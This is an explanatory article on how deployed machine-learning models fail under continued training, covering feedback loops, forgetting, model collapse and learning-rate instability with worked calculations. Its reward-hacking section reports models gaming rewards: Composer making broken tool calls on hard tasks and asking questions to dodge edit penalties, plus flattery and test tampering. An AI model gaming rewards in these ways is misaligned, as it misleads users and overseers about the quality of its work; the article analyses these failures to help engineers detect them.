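# How Continued Training Fails in Deployed Machine-Learning Systems: Runaway Updates, Distorted Data, Forgetting and Interference

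## How models are trained after release and how that training fails

Continued training means training a machine-learning model further after people have begun to use it. A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour mainly from examples, rather than following rules that somebody wrote. Models that rank videos, complete code, forecast orders or answer chat questions may all be trained this way, some every few seconds and others every few months. Their owners retrain them because the world changes and because daily use produces new examples at little cost.

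The same training can make a working model worse. An update can set off further updates in the same direction. The new data can misrepresent the task, the model can lose abilities, and a change to one model can break another that depends on it.

### The vocabulary of training

The *weights* of a model are the adjustable numbers inside it, and training consists of changing them. A training program runs a batch of examples through the model and compares each prediction with the example's label, the answer that counts as right. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines the *loss* for an example as the difference between the two. For a language model, a program that predicts text piece by piece, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, give the usual formula:

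loss = −(1/T) × the sum, over all T words of a passage, of log P(word, given the words before it)

P is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A word with a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the sum, and a word with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6, so confident mistakes add the most.

The *gradient* is a list with one number per weight, and each number measures how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. An *update* moves every weight a short way in the opposite direction:

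new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The *learning rate* sets the size of the step. With a weight of 2.0, a gradient of 3 and a learning rate of 0.01, the new weight is 1.97. A learning rate of 1 would change the weight to −1, which may well be far past the value that reduces the loss. Engineers therefore periodically save a copy of all the weights, called a *checkpoint*, so they can return a deployed system to an earlier one (a *rollback*) if later training goes badly. *Fine-tuning* trains an already trained model further on a narrower set of examples, such as good answers to instructions.

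Some tasks have no single right answer. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces an output, a person or a program gives it a score called the *reward signal*, and the update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives a simple example. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. Suppose Tab should show a suggestion only when the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. The reward can then be 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, which is positive only when p is above 25%. Cursor's real reward is more complicated but follows the same idea. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions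 than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

### The retraining cycle

Training a model after release is a repeating cycle in which engineers collect records of its interactions with users, filter and score them, update the weights, evaluate the new version and release it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes this cycle for Composer, Cursor's coding assistant. Cursor logs how programmers respond to the current version and turns billions of tokens (word fragments) from these sessions into rewards. It then uses the rewards to update the weights, runs the new version through a set of coding tests and releases it if nothing important has got worse. Each cycle takes about five hours. In a trial that compared versions on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages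 fell by 3.13%.

Cursor hurries because the formula it uses to estimate the gradient of the reward holds only for *on-policy data*, meaning outputs from the same version of the model that is being trained. After one update, the old logs come from a different version. The Composer team also says that stale data make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it still helps.

ChatGPT is updated less often. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to its GPT-4o model in about a year, each combining many small changes that engineers had tested separately. Each combined update then went through automatic tests on stored questions, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, safety tests, and a trial with a small number of users. Only these later checks can reveal what the changes do together, because the earlier tests cover single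 changes.

### Continuous updating, periodic retraining and stored notes

A conference talk reported by AI Engineer (2026) describes a range of training schemes, from training on a single batch of historical records, through daily batches, to updating the model between one request and the next. Recommendation systems are near the fast end of this range. Na, Yin and colleagues (2026) report in *Memory Layer* that an Instagram model that helps select short videos trains on a live stream of activity, and that the system sends new numerical descriptions of the videos to the servers every 15 seconds. In an experiment on advertising clicks, *Monolith* (2022) found that predictions improved steadily as the serving model received new weights more often.

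Many teams retrain periodically instead, and they choose their schedules more for convenience than on the basis of measurements. The engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) retrained anywhere from hourly to every few months, and none reported a scientific procedure for choosing how often. One team started a new run whenever the last one finished, which took three or four hours. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) describes risks at both extremes. A model that is retrained monthly may be stale, while one that is retrained hourly can train on corrupt records before the data checks catch them.

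Operators can also retrain a model only when monitoring detects a problem. *MLOps Monitoring at Scale for Digital Platforms* (2025) applied a statistical test to forecasting errors in 32 London boroughs and retrained a borough's model when its errors became unstable. Most models needed retraining about once a week, and some only every few weeks. In *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026), a cautious learned policy for deciding when to retrain beat a fixed schedule that retrained equally often, which suggests that timing matters as well as frequency.

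Providers of large language models usually update them centrally every few weeks or months, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026). Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, think that models trained by reinforcement learning should never stop learning wherever a trustworthy reward is still available after release. They argue that no fixed version stays best, because the world contains more situations than any model can represent. One of their examples is a matching system at the ride-hailing company Lyft, which learned from live results and brought in over $30 million of extra revenue a year.

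The case for leaving a model's weights alone is that earlier tests no longer certify the model once the weights change. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) observes that benchmark reports, security reviews and integration tests all refer to one exact set of weights. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed model degrades too, and recommend constant evaluation with a fallback version available. Their approach depends on good evaluation that keeps pace with the updates.

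A system can also learn without changing its weights, by keeping notes. Tablan and Taylor (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, gave two language models an external memory that turned feedback on each task into short written rules and retrieved them later. The models' success rates rose over repeated trials with the memory but stayed flat without it. But notes can be overwritten too. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight ways of updating a model, including GEPA, which rewrites only the model's instructions. Over three monthly rounds of changed Wikipedia facts, GEPA picked up the changes better than any other method, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1 because new edits had overwritten instructions that the old answers relied on.

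### Four failures at one support desk

An imaginary software company receives 2,000 support tickets a week. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, gives each ticket a score between 0 and 1 for every queue, such as billing, technical faults or data-deletion requests. The ticket goes to the queue with the highest score. The queue where staff finally close the ticket becomes its label, and every Sunday engineers fine-tune the classifier on the past week's labelled tickets.

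A *runaway update* is a change to a model that makes further change in the same direction more likely or larger. Before the company had a classifier, staff sorted tickets by hand. Of every 100 customers who could not open an invoice, they sent 55 to billing and 45 to the technical team. The classifier learns these proportions and scores such tickets at 0.55 for billing. Since the software always picks the highest score, all 100 now go to billing. The billing staff pass 10 on and handle the other 90 as best they can. Sunday's labels therefore split 90 to 10, and the billing score rises towards 0.9. Tickets with similar wording, about invoices that will not print, may start going to billing next, although the customers' problems have not changed.

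The underlying cause is a *feedback loop*, a cycle in which a model's outputs influence the data it later trains on. The records are also incomplete, because the system observes outcomes only where it acted and has no data on what would have happened otherwise. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) calls this selective feedback. So nobody at the company finds out how the technical team would have handled those 90 tickets.

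*Distorted data* is training data that misrepresents the task through bias, error, tampering or the model's own outputs. At the end of a busy quarter, the support staff rush to close tickets and leave the menu on its first entry, "general question". On Sunday the classifier trains on several hundred wrong labels. These labels would be wrong even if a person had routed every ticket, so fixing the feedback loop would not remove them.

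*Catastrophic forgetting* is a large loss of earlier abilities caused by training on something new. The company normally gets five data-deletion requests a week, but then gets none for two months. Over eight Sundays, fine-tuning adjusts the classifier's weights to suit other tickets, with no deletion requests in the training data to counteract the change. When a deletion request finally arrives, the classifier sends it to billing. Overall accuracy hardly changes, because deletion requests normally make up only five in 2,000 tickets, or 0.25 per cent.

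*Cross-system interference* occurs when changing one model or function harms another that shares its weights, inputs or data. The company also has a staffing model, which counts the tickets with a billing score above 0.8. Because half of all billing tickets used to score that high, the model has learned to double the count, so it correctly forecast 600 billing tickets when 300 scored above 0.8. One Sunday's update makes the classifier more confident, and 540 of the same 600 tickets now score above 0.8. The staffing model therefore forecasts 1,080, even though the classifier may still have sent every ticket to the right queue. In this example, the classifier is the *upstream* model and the staffing model, which uses its scores, is the *downstream* model.

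### Reward hacking

Suppose the company drops the labels and gives the classifier one point for each ticket that the receiving team doesn't pass on to another team. Training can raise the score by making the classifier send every doubtful ticket to the team least likely to pass it on. Raising the reward score without doing what its designers wanted it to measure is called *reward hacking*.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes reward hacking as a gap between the true value of an output and the reward it receives. It occurs when training shifts a model towards outputs whose reward is high while their true value falls. Early in training, reward and true value tend to rise together. Strong optimisation then drives the model towards unusual outputs, of a kind rarely used in building the scoring system, and for these the score stops tracking quality.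 The survey links this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

The ways of gaming the reward range from shallow to drastic. A model may pad its answers, flatter the user, invent reasoning to justify a lucky answer, exploit the scoring model's biases, or tamper with the tests. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) retells the classic example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it closes its cameras.

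Cursor found two less obvious failures while training Composer. Its engineers at first discarded every example in which the model made an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). Composer therefore received no penalty for a broken call on a hard task, and it learned to make such calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. The engineers fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. The rate of edits would have dropped steeply if the engineers had not noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* reports similar problems with a company's in-house language model, where training for different skills produced needless tool calls and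 padded answers.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to hide from real users than from simulated ones, because people who need working code notice when they do not get it. This depends on the reward capturing what users want, which it did not do in either Composer case. A faulty reward is a form of distorted data, and it can also produce a runaway update once hacked outputs fill the logs for the next round of training.

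### Drift and serving faults

A model can get worse without any training. In *drift*, the data a model receives changes after it was trained. For example, the support company launches a mobile app, and customers write to the classifier about screens that were not in its training data. More training is the usual remedy for drift, but training causes the four failures, so an engineer needs to tell them apart. One test is to run last month's checkpoint and this week's on the same carefully labelled tickets. If the newer one does worse, training has harmed it. If the old checkpoint does worse on this week's tickets than it did on last month's, the tickets have drifted.

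The distinction is less clear when a model changes its own surroundings. Behdin and colleagues list four sources of change after release: the model's own actions, outside events, new goals that people set, and situations that never came up in training. Lyft's system is an example of the first, because each match moves a driver and so changes which matches are possible next. Such effects form a feedback loop, in the sense used here, only when they return to the model through its training data.

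The software that serves a model can also be at fault. Na and colleagues found that Instagram's older serving system used descriptions of videos from a checkpoint that could be hours old, while training always used the latest one. This difference, along with missing entries and mismatched data sources, caused a 5–12% gap between the model's error measure in training and in use, even though the weights in training were sound. Engineers can look for such a fault by running the same input through the training copy and the live copy and comparing the answers.

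### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical analysis can prove when an update rule will run away or when repeated training on a model's own outputs destroys variety (*model collapse*), but only under assumptions that a deployed system may not meet. Controlled experiments can isolate a cause by changing one thing at a time, but they often use small models and short sequences of tasks. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* ran its main comparison on a single model with eight billion weights. Records of large training runs show instability step by step at full scale, but they seldom include a second run without the suspected cause. Incident reports, such as OpenAI's on an overly flattering update, establish that a failure reached the public, but the company chooses what to disclose. Engineers' accounts and outage counts show what goes wrong in ordinary work, though the samples are small, memories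 are imperfect and record-keeping is uneven.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) found few genuine production cases. Many papers that called their work "real-world" reported only results from simulators or from replaying old data, so the label needs checking in each case.

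## Mathematical models of runaway updates, feedback and forgetting

Four short calculations show how training can damage a model even when the software works as intended. Each uses only one or two adjustable numbers, so a reader can check every step by hand. Some of their assumptions do not hold for large models.

### Learning rates that are too large

Take a model with a single weight w and the loss ½λw². The best possible weight is 0. The number λ is the *curvature* of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the weight moves. The gradient is λw, so with a learning rate η one update gives

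new w = w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w

Every update multiplies the weight by the same factor. The weight shrinks towards 0 if the factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires ηλ to be less than 2. If ηλ exceeds 2, each update overshoots 0 and lands further from it on the other side. The gradient is larger there, so the next overshoot is larger still, and training *diverges*.

Let λ = 10 and let the weight start at 1, where the loss is 5. With a learning rate of η = 0.19, each update multiplies the weight by −0.9, and after 50 updates the weight is about 0.005 and the loss about 0.0001. If the learning rate is raised by roughly a tenth, to η = 0.21, each update multiplies the weight by −1.1, and after 50 updates the weight is about 117 and the loss about 69,000.

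When a model has many weights, its loss has a different curvature in each direction. If the loss is quadratic (it contains no powers higher than squares), training proceeds independently along perpendicular directions, and the largest curvature limits the learning rate η. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with curvatures of 20 and 1. Training settles with η = 0.09 and diverges with η = 0.11, although the flatter direction alone would tolerate any rate below 2.

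The loss of a neural network is not quadratic, and its curvature changes during training. Cohen and colleagues trained small image classifiers, computing each update from the whole training set, and tracked the largest curvature. It tended to rise until it reached 2/η, the value beyond which training on a quadratic loss would diverge. In one run with η = 0.01, the limit was 200. Once the curvature passed it, the weights began to swing back and forth by growing amounts, as the formula predicts, and about 215 updates later the loss jumped. The loss then resumed falling, though with many short-term rises, while the curvature stayed at or just above the limit. They called this regime the *edge of stability*. Runs with small enough learning rates avoided it but trained more slowly. In one comparison, a run that stayed below the limit took 3,700 updates, while a faster one took 1,000.

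Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, looked for the same regime in language models with up to 787 million weights. They took more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs, replaced the real loss near each checkpoint with a quadratic approximation, and simulated further training at several learning rates. At many checkpoints, the simulation was stable at the rate in use but unstable at a slightly higher one. The gap between these rates was wider when each update used a small batch of examples, and late in training once the learning rate had dropped far enough. Runs with very high learning rates exceeded the stability limit. At a peak rate of 0.04, the actual rate was about ten times the estimated limit, and the finished models were worse.

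The quadratic approximation also failed at the same checkpoints in directions where the loss curved downwards, making λ negative. The factor 1 − ηλ is then above 1 for every positive learning rate, so the approximation predicts divergence however small the steps are, but the real runs stayed stable. A quadratic approximation can therefore describe the next few updates of a large model, but it cannot forecast a long run.

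Most language models also use a more elaborate update than the one above. The *Adam* method averages recent gradients and rescales the step for each weight according to how large its gradients have been. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives its limit as

rescaled curvature = (2/η) × (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

where β₁ sets how long the averaging remembers. The usual setting of 0.9 gives 38/η in place of 2/η. Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Curvature*, tracked this rescaled curvature in models with up to 3 billion weights, at a deliberately high learning rate. A model with 8 layers trained smoothly. Models with 16 and 32 layers crossed the limit while the learning rate was still rising, and diverged. The deeper models were also larger, so this comparison alone does not isolate depth. In a further experiment, Ramasinghe and colleagues kept half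 the layers of the 16-layer model inactive until the learning rate had peaked, which held the curvature down. That model trained successfully on all three data sets they tried, while the unmodified one diverged on two. Surges in curvature may likewise explain some of the loss spikes in large training runs.

When Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate partway through a run, the curvature immediately began to rise again and leveled off only near the new, higher limit. A model that finished its original training at a low rate may therefore have too much curvature for a higher one. If engineers resume training at the old peak rate, the first updates may be unstable even though that rate worked before.

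### Retraining that changes its own data

The software company's support desk can illustrate feedback too. Suppose a model estimates how many minutes a ticket will take, and staff see the estimate. They work faster when it is short and take their time when it is long. If the estimate is θ, the average handling time is μ + εθ. Here μ is the time that does not depend on the estimate, and ε measures how strongly staff respond to it. With a squared loss, the best single estimate is the average of the data, so each retraining gives

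new θ = μ + εθ

The estimate stops changing when θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε). Each retraining multiplies the distance from that value by ε, so the estimate settles there only if ε is between −1 and 1, just as the weight above shrank only if its factor was in that range.

With μ = 6 and ε = 0.5, successive estimates are 6, 9, 10.5 and 11.25 minutes, approaching 12. With ε = 1.1, they are 6, 12.6 and 19.9, and the estimate reaches 111 minutes after ten retrainings. The engineers fit the latest data perfectly at every stage. If ε is below −1, the estimates alternately rise and fall by growing amounts.

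Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed the general theory. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict, as when a bank charges a risky borrower more interest and so makes default more likely. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it brings about returns the same model. They prove that retraining converges to a single stable model when

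ε < γ/β

In this general form, the data produced by two versions of the model differ by at most ε times the distance between their weights. The number γ is the smallest curvature of the loss in any direction, and it must be above zero. The number β limits how quickly the gradient changes when either the weights or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the handling-time example, the loss for a ticket that takes y minutes is ½(y − θ)², so γ and β are both 1 and the condition is again that ε be less than 1.

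Perdomo and colleagues also show that violating any one of these requirements can keep retraining from ever settling. In one of their examples, every outcome is 1 when the model predicts less than a half and 0 otherwise, so with each retraining the prediction switches between 1 and 0 forever. The support desk's ticket classifier has a similar weakness because it sends each ticket to the queue with the highest score. A change in a score from 0.49 to 0.51 can move every ticket of that kind, so no modest value of ε describes how the data respond.

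A stable model may not be the best one. In another of their examples, a feature X is either 1 or −1, and the chance that a coin lands heads is ½ + (μ + εθ)X. The model predicts ½ + θX. Retraining settles at θ = μ/(1 − ε), but the squared loss on the data the model brings about is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ and ε both 0.2, retraining gives θ = 0.25 and an average loss of 0.1875, while the best model has θ = 0.33 and an average loss of 0.1833. The model with the larger θ does slightly better because its predictions make the coin's outcomes more predictable. Retraining can't reach it because each round treats the latest data as fixed. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the gap between the stable and best models is small when the data respond weakly to the model and the loss is strongly curved. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out that in general a stable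 model can be far from the best, and they give methods that search for the best one directly.

Large neural networks do not satisfy the theorem's conditions, because it requires the loss to curve upward in every direction and Cai and colleagues found downward curvature throughout the training of language models. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids part of the difficulty by making the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its weights, which makes sense because users respond to a model's outputs. Two other requirements are hard to meet in any deployed system. The same model must always lead to the same data, which rules out drift from outside causes, and an operator must know ε to check the condition. Measuring ε requires releasing different versions of the model and comparing the resulting data.

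### Records that exist only where a model acted

The handling-time model receives data on every ticket. Feedback can do more harm when a system's predictions determine where it collects data. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software that uses crime records to decide where to send police. The paper models this process with an urn containing red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day an officer draws a ball, visits the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

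Suppose a visit to A has a 10% chance of finding a crime and a visit to B has an 11% chance. If half the balls are red, the chance that the next new ball is red is 10/(10 + 11), or 47.6%, so new balls tend to pull the red share below a half. Once the share has fallen to 47.6%, the chance drops to 45.2%. The downward pull continues at every share above zero, and Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run the officer goes only to B. If the two areas have equal crime rates, the share settles at a random value. Starting from one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely, so the records never reveal that the crime rates are equal.

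The theorem describes the urn's long-run limit, which the urn approaches very slowly when the rates are this similar. On average, the number of black balls grows roughly as the number of red balls to the power 1.1. Starting from one of each, red balls still make up about a fifth of the urn when it holds a million red balls. The process is faster when the rates differ more or when older balls are removed. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day, and gave each ball a 1% chance of removal per round to mimic software that ignores old records. Within 1,000 simulated days, nearly all visits went to the first area, although it had only 56.7% of the estimated crime.

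Reports from residents reduce a complete runaway to a moderate error, because they arrive whether or not an officer is present. Ensign and colleagues derive a formula for the final split of visits when the records include both officers' discoveries and residents' reports. If the two count equally, area A in the 10% and 11% example ends up with 46.4% of visits, close to its 47.6% share of crime. For the two Oakland areas, the formula gives the busier one about 60% of visits instead of 56.7%.

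The remaining error comes from counting discoveries without allowing for how often the officer visits each area. Discarding some of the discoveries corrects it. If 90% of visits go to A, the software keeps each discovery in A with a probability of 10%, and each discovery in B with a probability of 90%. If x is the share of visits to A, new red balls arrive at a rate of x × (crime rate in A) × (1 − x), and new black balls at (1 − x) × (crime rate in B) × x. Both rates contain the factor x × (1 − x), so the balls enter in proportion to the crime rates. Ensign and colleagues applied the same filter to the inputs of PredPol, a commercial policing program, in simulated years based on Oakland data. The filtered results were still noisy but centred on the correct split, whereas the unfiltered allocation varied wildly from run to run.

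This correction depends on officers finding crime at its true rate wherever they go, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it may fail otherwise. It also depends on officers visiting every area at least occasionally. At the support desk, all invoice tickets now go to the billing team, so there are no results from the technical team to reweight. The company would have to send the technical team a few randomly chosen invoice tickets to find out how well it handles them.

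### Why learning a new task damages an old one

A model can also lose abilities when its new data are entirely correct. Let w be the weights after training on an old task, and let Δ be the change that later training makes to them. For small changes, calculus gives

change in old loss ≈ g·Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

The first term multiplies each weight's change by the matching entry of g, the gradient of the old loss, and adds up the results. In the second term, H is the *Hessian*, the table of all second derivatives of the old loss, which describes the loss's curvature in every direction.

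Once the model has fully learned the old task, w lies at the bottom of a valley in the old loss. The slope there is zero, so the first term disappears. As *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) explains, forgetting then depends on the curvature term, which has a simple form:

forgetting ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × (curvature in that direction)

Once a model has finished learning a task, moving its weights twice as far in the same direction increases the loss on that task four times as much, while moving them in a direction where the loss is flat does not increase it. If the model has not finished learning the old task, the slope of the loss also matters, and new training may improve performance on the old task.

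A model with two weights shows both effects. It predicts by multiplying each input number by its weight and adding the results. The weights (1, 0) give the correct answer 1 for the old input (1, 0). The new task is to answer 0 for the input (1, 1), for which the model currently answers 1. The gradient points along the input, so training lowers both weights equally, to (0.5, −0.5). The new answer is correct, but the old answer has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

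This loss was avoidable, because the weights (1, −1) fit both tasks. Training did not reach them because nothing in the new data favours them. The weights moved a distance of 0.71, while reaching (1, −1) would have taken a distance of 1. The longer path changes only the second weight, which the old task does not use, so the old loss has zero curvature along it. Along the path that training took, the curvature and the squared distance are both 0.5, so the formula gives ½ × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, which is exactly the old loss at the new weights if the loss is half the squared error. Limiting how far the weights move is therefore a crude safeguard. Elastic weight consolidation, a method for reducing forgetting, instead penalises movement mainly in the directions to which the old task is sensitive.

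Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, analyse this kind of model with any number of weights and tasks. They assume that many sets of weights fit each task and that at least one set fits them all. Training on a task then moves the weights to the nearest point that fits it. In the example, returning to the old task moves the weights to (1, −0.5), and repeating the new one moves them to (0.75, −0.75). The error on the old task is now 0.25 instead of 0.5, and each further cycle halves it again. Revisiting old data therefore moves the model towards weights that fit both tasks.

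Forgetting depends on the angle between the tasks. Two tasks whose inputs point in the same direction, or at right angles, cause no forgetting in this setting. Forgetting is greatest at 45 degrees after one pass, as in the example, and at a small angle after many cycles. Nearly identical tasks cause little forgetting at first, but each round of training on a task also brings the weights only slightly closer to the shared solution.

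The order of tasks also matters. Evron and colleagues call forgetting catastrophic if, in the worst case, the average error on earlier tasks does not fall towards zero as training continues. They construct a long sequence of tasks, each seen once, after which the model has forgotten almost everything. Neighbouring tasks are so similar that training makes little progress from one to the next, while the last task is nearly at right angles to most of the earlier ones. If a fixed set of tasks repeats in cycles or in random order, forgetting must eventually fall towards zero.

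Later work shows that repetition is unnecessary if the order is random. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) proves that after k tasks, average forgetting is at most 7 divided by the fourth root of k − 1, on a scale where total forgetting is 1. This bound is weak in practice, since it falls below 0.1 only after about 24 million tasks. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025) proves a much faster decline, proportional to 1/k, for training with a penalty on changing the weights that increases on a suitable schedule. No method can achieve a better rate in general. Neither result covers a company that doesn't control the order in which its data arrives and may, for example, go two months without a deletion request.

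The second-order formula is a fair approximation for large models when the weights change little. Long training leaves the slope small, though not zero. Cai and colleagues found that after the start of training, the strongest downward curvature in their language models was less than a tenth of the strongest upward curvature, so in that sense the weights were close to a minimum. No theorem establishes how far fine-tuning can move the weights before the approximation fails.

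Some experiments support its main prediction, that a flatter valley means less forgetting. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) measured the curvature after fine-tuning on different safety tasks and found it lower for a task that models forgot less, although the estimate used only 50 examples. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately changed the curvature, using a training method that keeps the loss low at nearby weights as well as at the current ones. When they fine-tuned models with 60 million weights on computer code, the loss on the original data rose by 0.1 instead of 0.5, for equal success on the code. The advantage persisted among models that had started from the same loss, so it was not merely because the flatter models had learned less. In a model with about a billion weights, a short period of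 this training reduced forgetting after fine-tuning on mathematics by 31%.

Watts and colleagues also found that higher learning rates in the original training led to less forgetting later. The edge of stability may explain this, because a higher rate lowers the curvature limit of 2/η and so keeps the valley flatter. The rate that gave the best results after fine-tuning was higher than the rate that gave the lowest loss before fine-tuning. Engineers who judge a model only by its original tests may therefore choose one that forgets easily.

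### A definition of forgetting without old tests

These results measure forgetting by the loss on old tasks, which combines the effect of forgetting with any improvement from the new data. *Forgetting Is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition that separates the two. If a model is trained on data generated from its own predictions, those predictions should stay the same on average, because the data contain nothing that the model did not already predict. If the average changes, the update has lost information. The *propensity to forget* is the size of that change after k such updates, measured as the difference between two probability distributions over future data.

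A learner that follows the rules of probability exactly passes this test. Suppose it has counted 3 heads and 1 tail, and so predicts heads with probability 3/4. An imagined head would raise the prediction to 4/5, and an imagined tail would lower it to 3/5. Weighting each result by its predicted probability gives an average of 3/4 × 4/5 + 1/4 × 3/5 = 3/4, the same as before. Sanati and colleagues prove the general result for exact Bayesian learning, in which a learner keeps a probability for every possible explanation and updates them all after each observation. Such a learner forgets nothing even though it changes with every observation, so a change in the weights is not in itself a sign of forgetting.

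Large neural networks keep one set of weights instead of a probability for every possible set, and exact Bayesian learning would take far too much computation. The ordinary gradient updates that Sanati and colleagues tested all caused some forgetting, even when the data did not change over time. The definition detects losses that a fixed set of test questions would miss, but it does not show whether the lost information mattered to anyone, so an operator worried about deletion requests still needs a test that includes them.

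### Training on a model's own output

Model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy in models that train repeatedly on model-generated data, is easiest to calculate for a Gaussian, or bell curve. A Gaussian is defined by its mean and its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. In each round of training, the new curve takes its mean and variance from n random points drawn from the previous curve.

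If the current variance is σ², the points lie at an average squared distance of σ² from the curve's mean. But the new curve measures spread around the mean of the sample, which misses the old mean by an average squared distance of σ²/n. The sample lies closer to its own mean by exactly this amount, so

expected new variance = σ² − σ²/n = (1 − 1/n)σ²

With n = 10, each round removes a tenth of the remaining expected variance, so only 0.5% is left after 50 rounds. The mean's expected squared distance from its starting point grows by as much as the expected variance shrinks. After 50 rounds, the mean has typically drifted by about one original standard deviation (the square root of the variance).

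Statisticians often divide by n − 1 instead of n to remove this bias. The expected variance then stays constant, but typical runs still collapse because sampling error accumulates from round to round. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a few runs with enormous variances keep the average from falling. With n = 10, the variance in a typical run falls to about 0.3% of its original value after 50 rounds.

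Keeping the original data prevents it in this model. Suppose the first curve is fitted to n real points, and each later round adds n generated points to the pool and discards nothing. At the jth fit, the new points make up 1/j of the pool, so they move the mean 1/j as far as they would if they replaced the old points, and the squared movement is smaller by a factor of j². The expected variance falls by the expected squared movement, so the jth fit multiplies it by 1 − 1/(nj²). The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.645, so the expected squared error of the mean never exceeds 1.645σ²/n, where σ² is now the variance of the real data, however many rounds there are.

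With n = 10 and a true variance of 1, the expected variances are:

| Number of fits | Only the newest 10 points | All points so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.852 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.845 |

By the fiftieth fit, only 2% of the pool is real data, but the curve still has most of its original width. The method works because old points stay in the pool and each new round of errors gets less weight. The pool therefore grows with every round, as does the computation needed to train on it.

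Another option is to include new real data in each round. If a tenth of every round's points are real, the expected mean follows the retraining formula from the handling-time example, with ε = 0.9. The real points pull the estimated mean back towards the true mean, and if the spread of the points stays fixed, the estimate's expected squared error levels off at about 5.3σ²/n. With no real data, ε is 1 and nothing corrects the drift.

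Sanati and colleagues connect this process to their definition of forgetting, since training on generated data is the test that the definition describes. Under that definition, any average change in the predictions counts as forgetting. They call this explanation tautological, and it does not show how quickly a given model will degrade. The Gaussian calculation gives a rate, but for a far simpler model. Language models train on so many examples that the factor 1 − 1/n would be almost 1. With a million points, halving the expected variance would take about 690,000 rounds.

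Rare cases are more vulnerable than this figure suggests. Deletion requests make up 0.25% of the support company's tickets. If a model generates 1,000 artificial tickets at the right proportions, there is an 8% chance that none is a deletion request. A successor that copies the observed proportions would then never generate one, and no later round could bring them back. Neural networks can generalise from similar tickets, so they may not lose a category so abruptly. But companies often filter generated data for quality or choose the most likely outputs, and either practice can remove unusual cases faster than random sampling does. The bounds above cover only sampling error, so they do not apply to data selected in either way.

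## Experiments that measure forgetting

### The addition experiment of 1989

The best-known early demonstration of catastrophic forgetting came from psychology. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add, to find out whether such networks could serve as models of human memory. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes the experiment. The network first practised the 17 "ones" sums (1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until it had learned them thoroughly. It then practised only the 17 "twos" sums, while McCloskey and Cohen kept testing it on the ones. Correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five passes through the twos, and to 1% after five more. By the fifteenth pass, the network answered none of the ones correctly.

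People forget less abruptly. In an older experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (such as "dax" with "regal") and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first list faded gradually.

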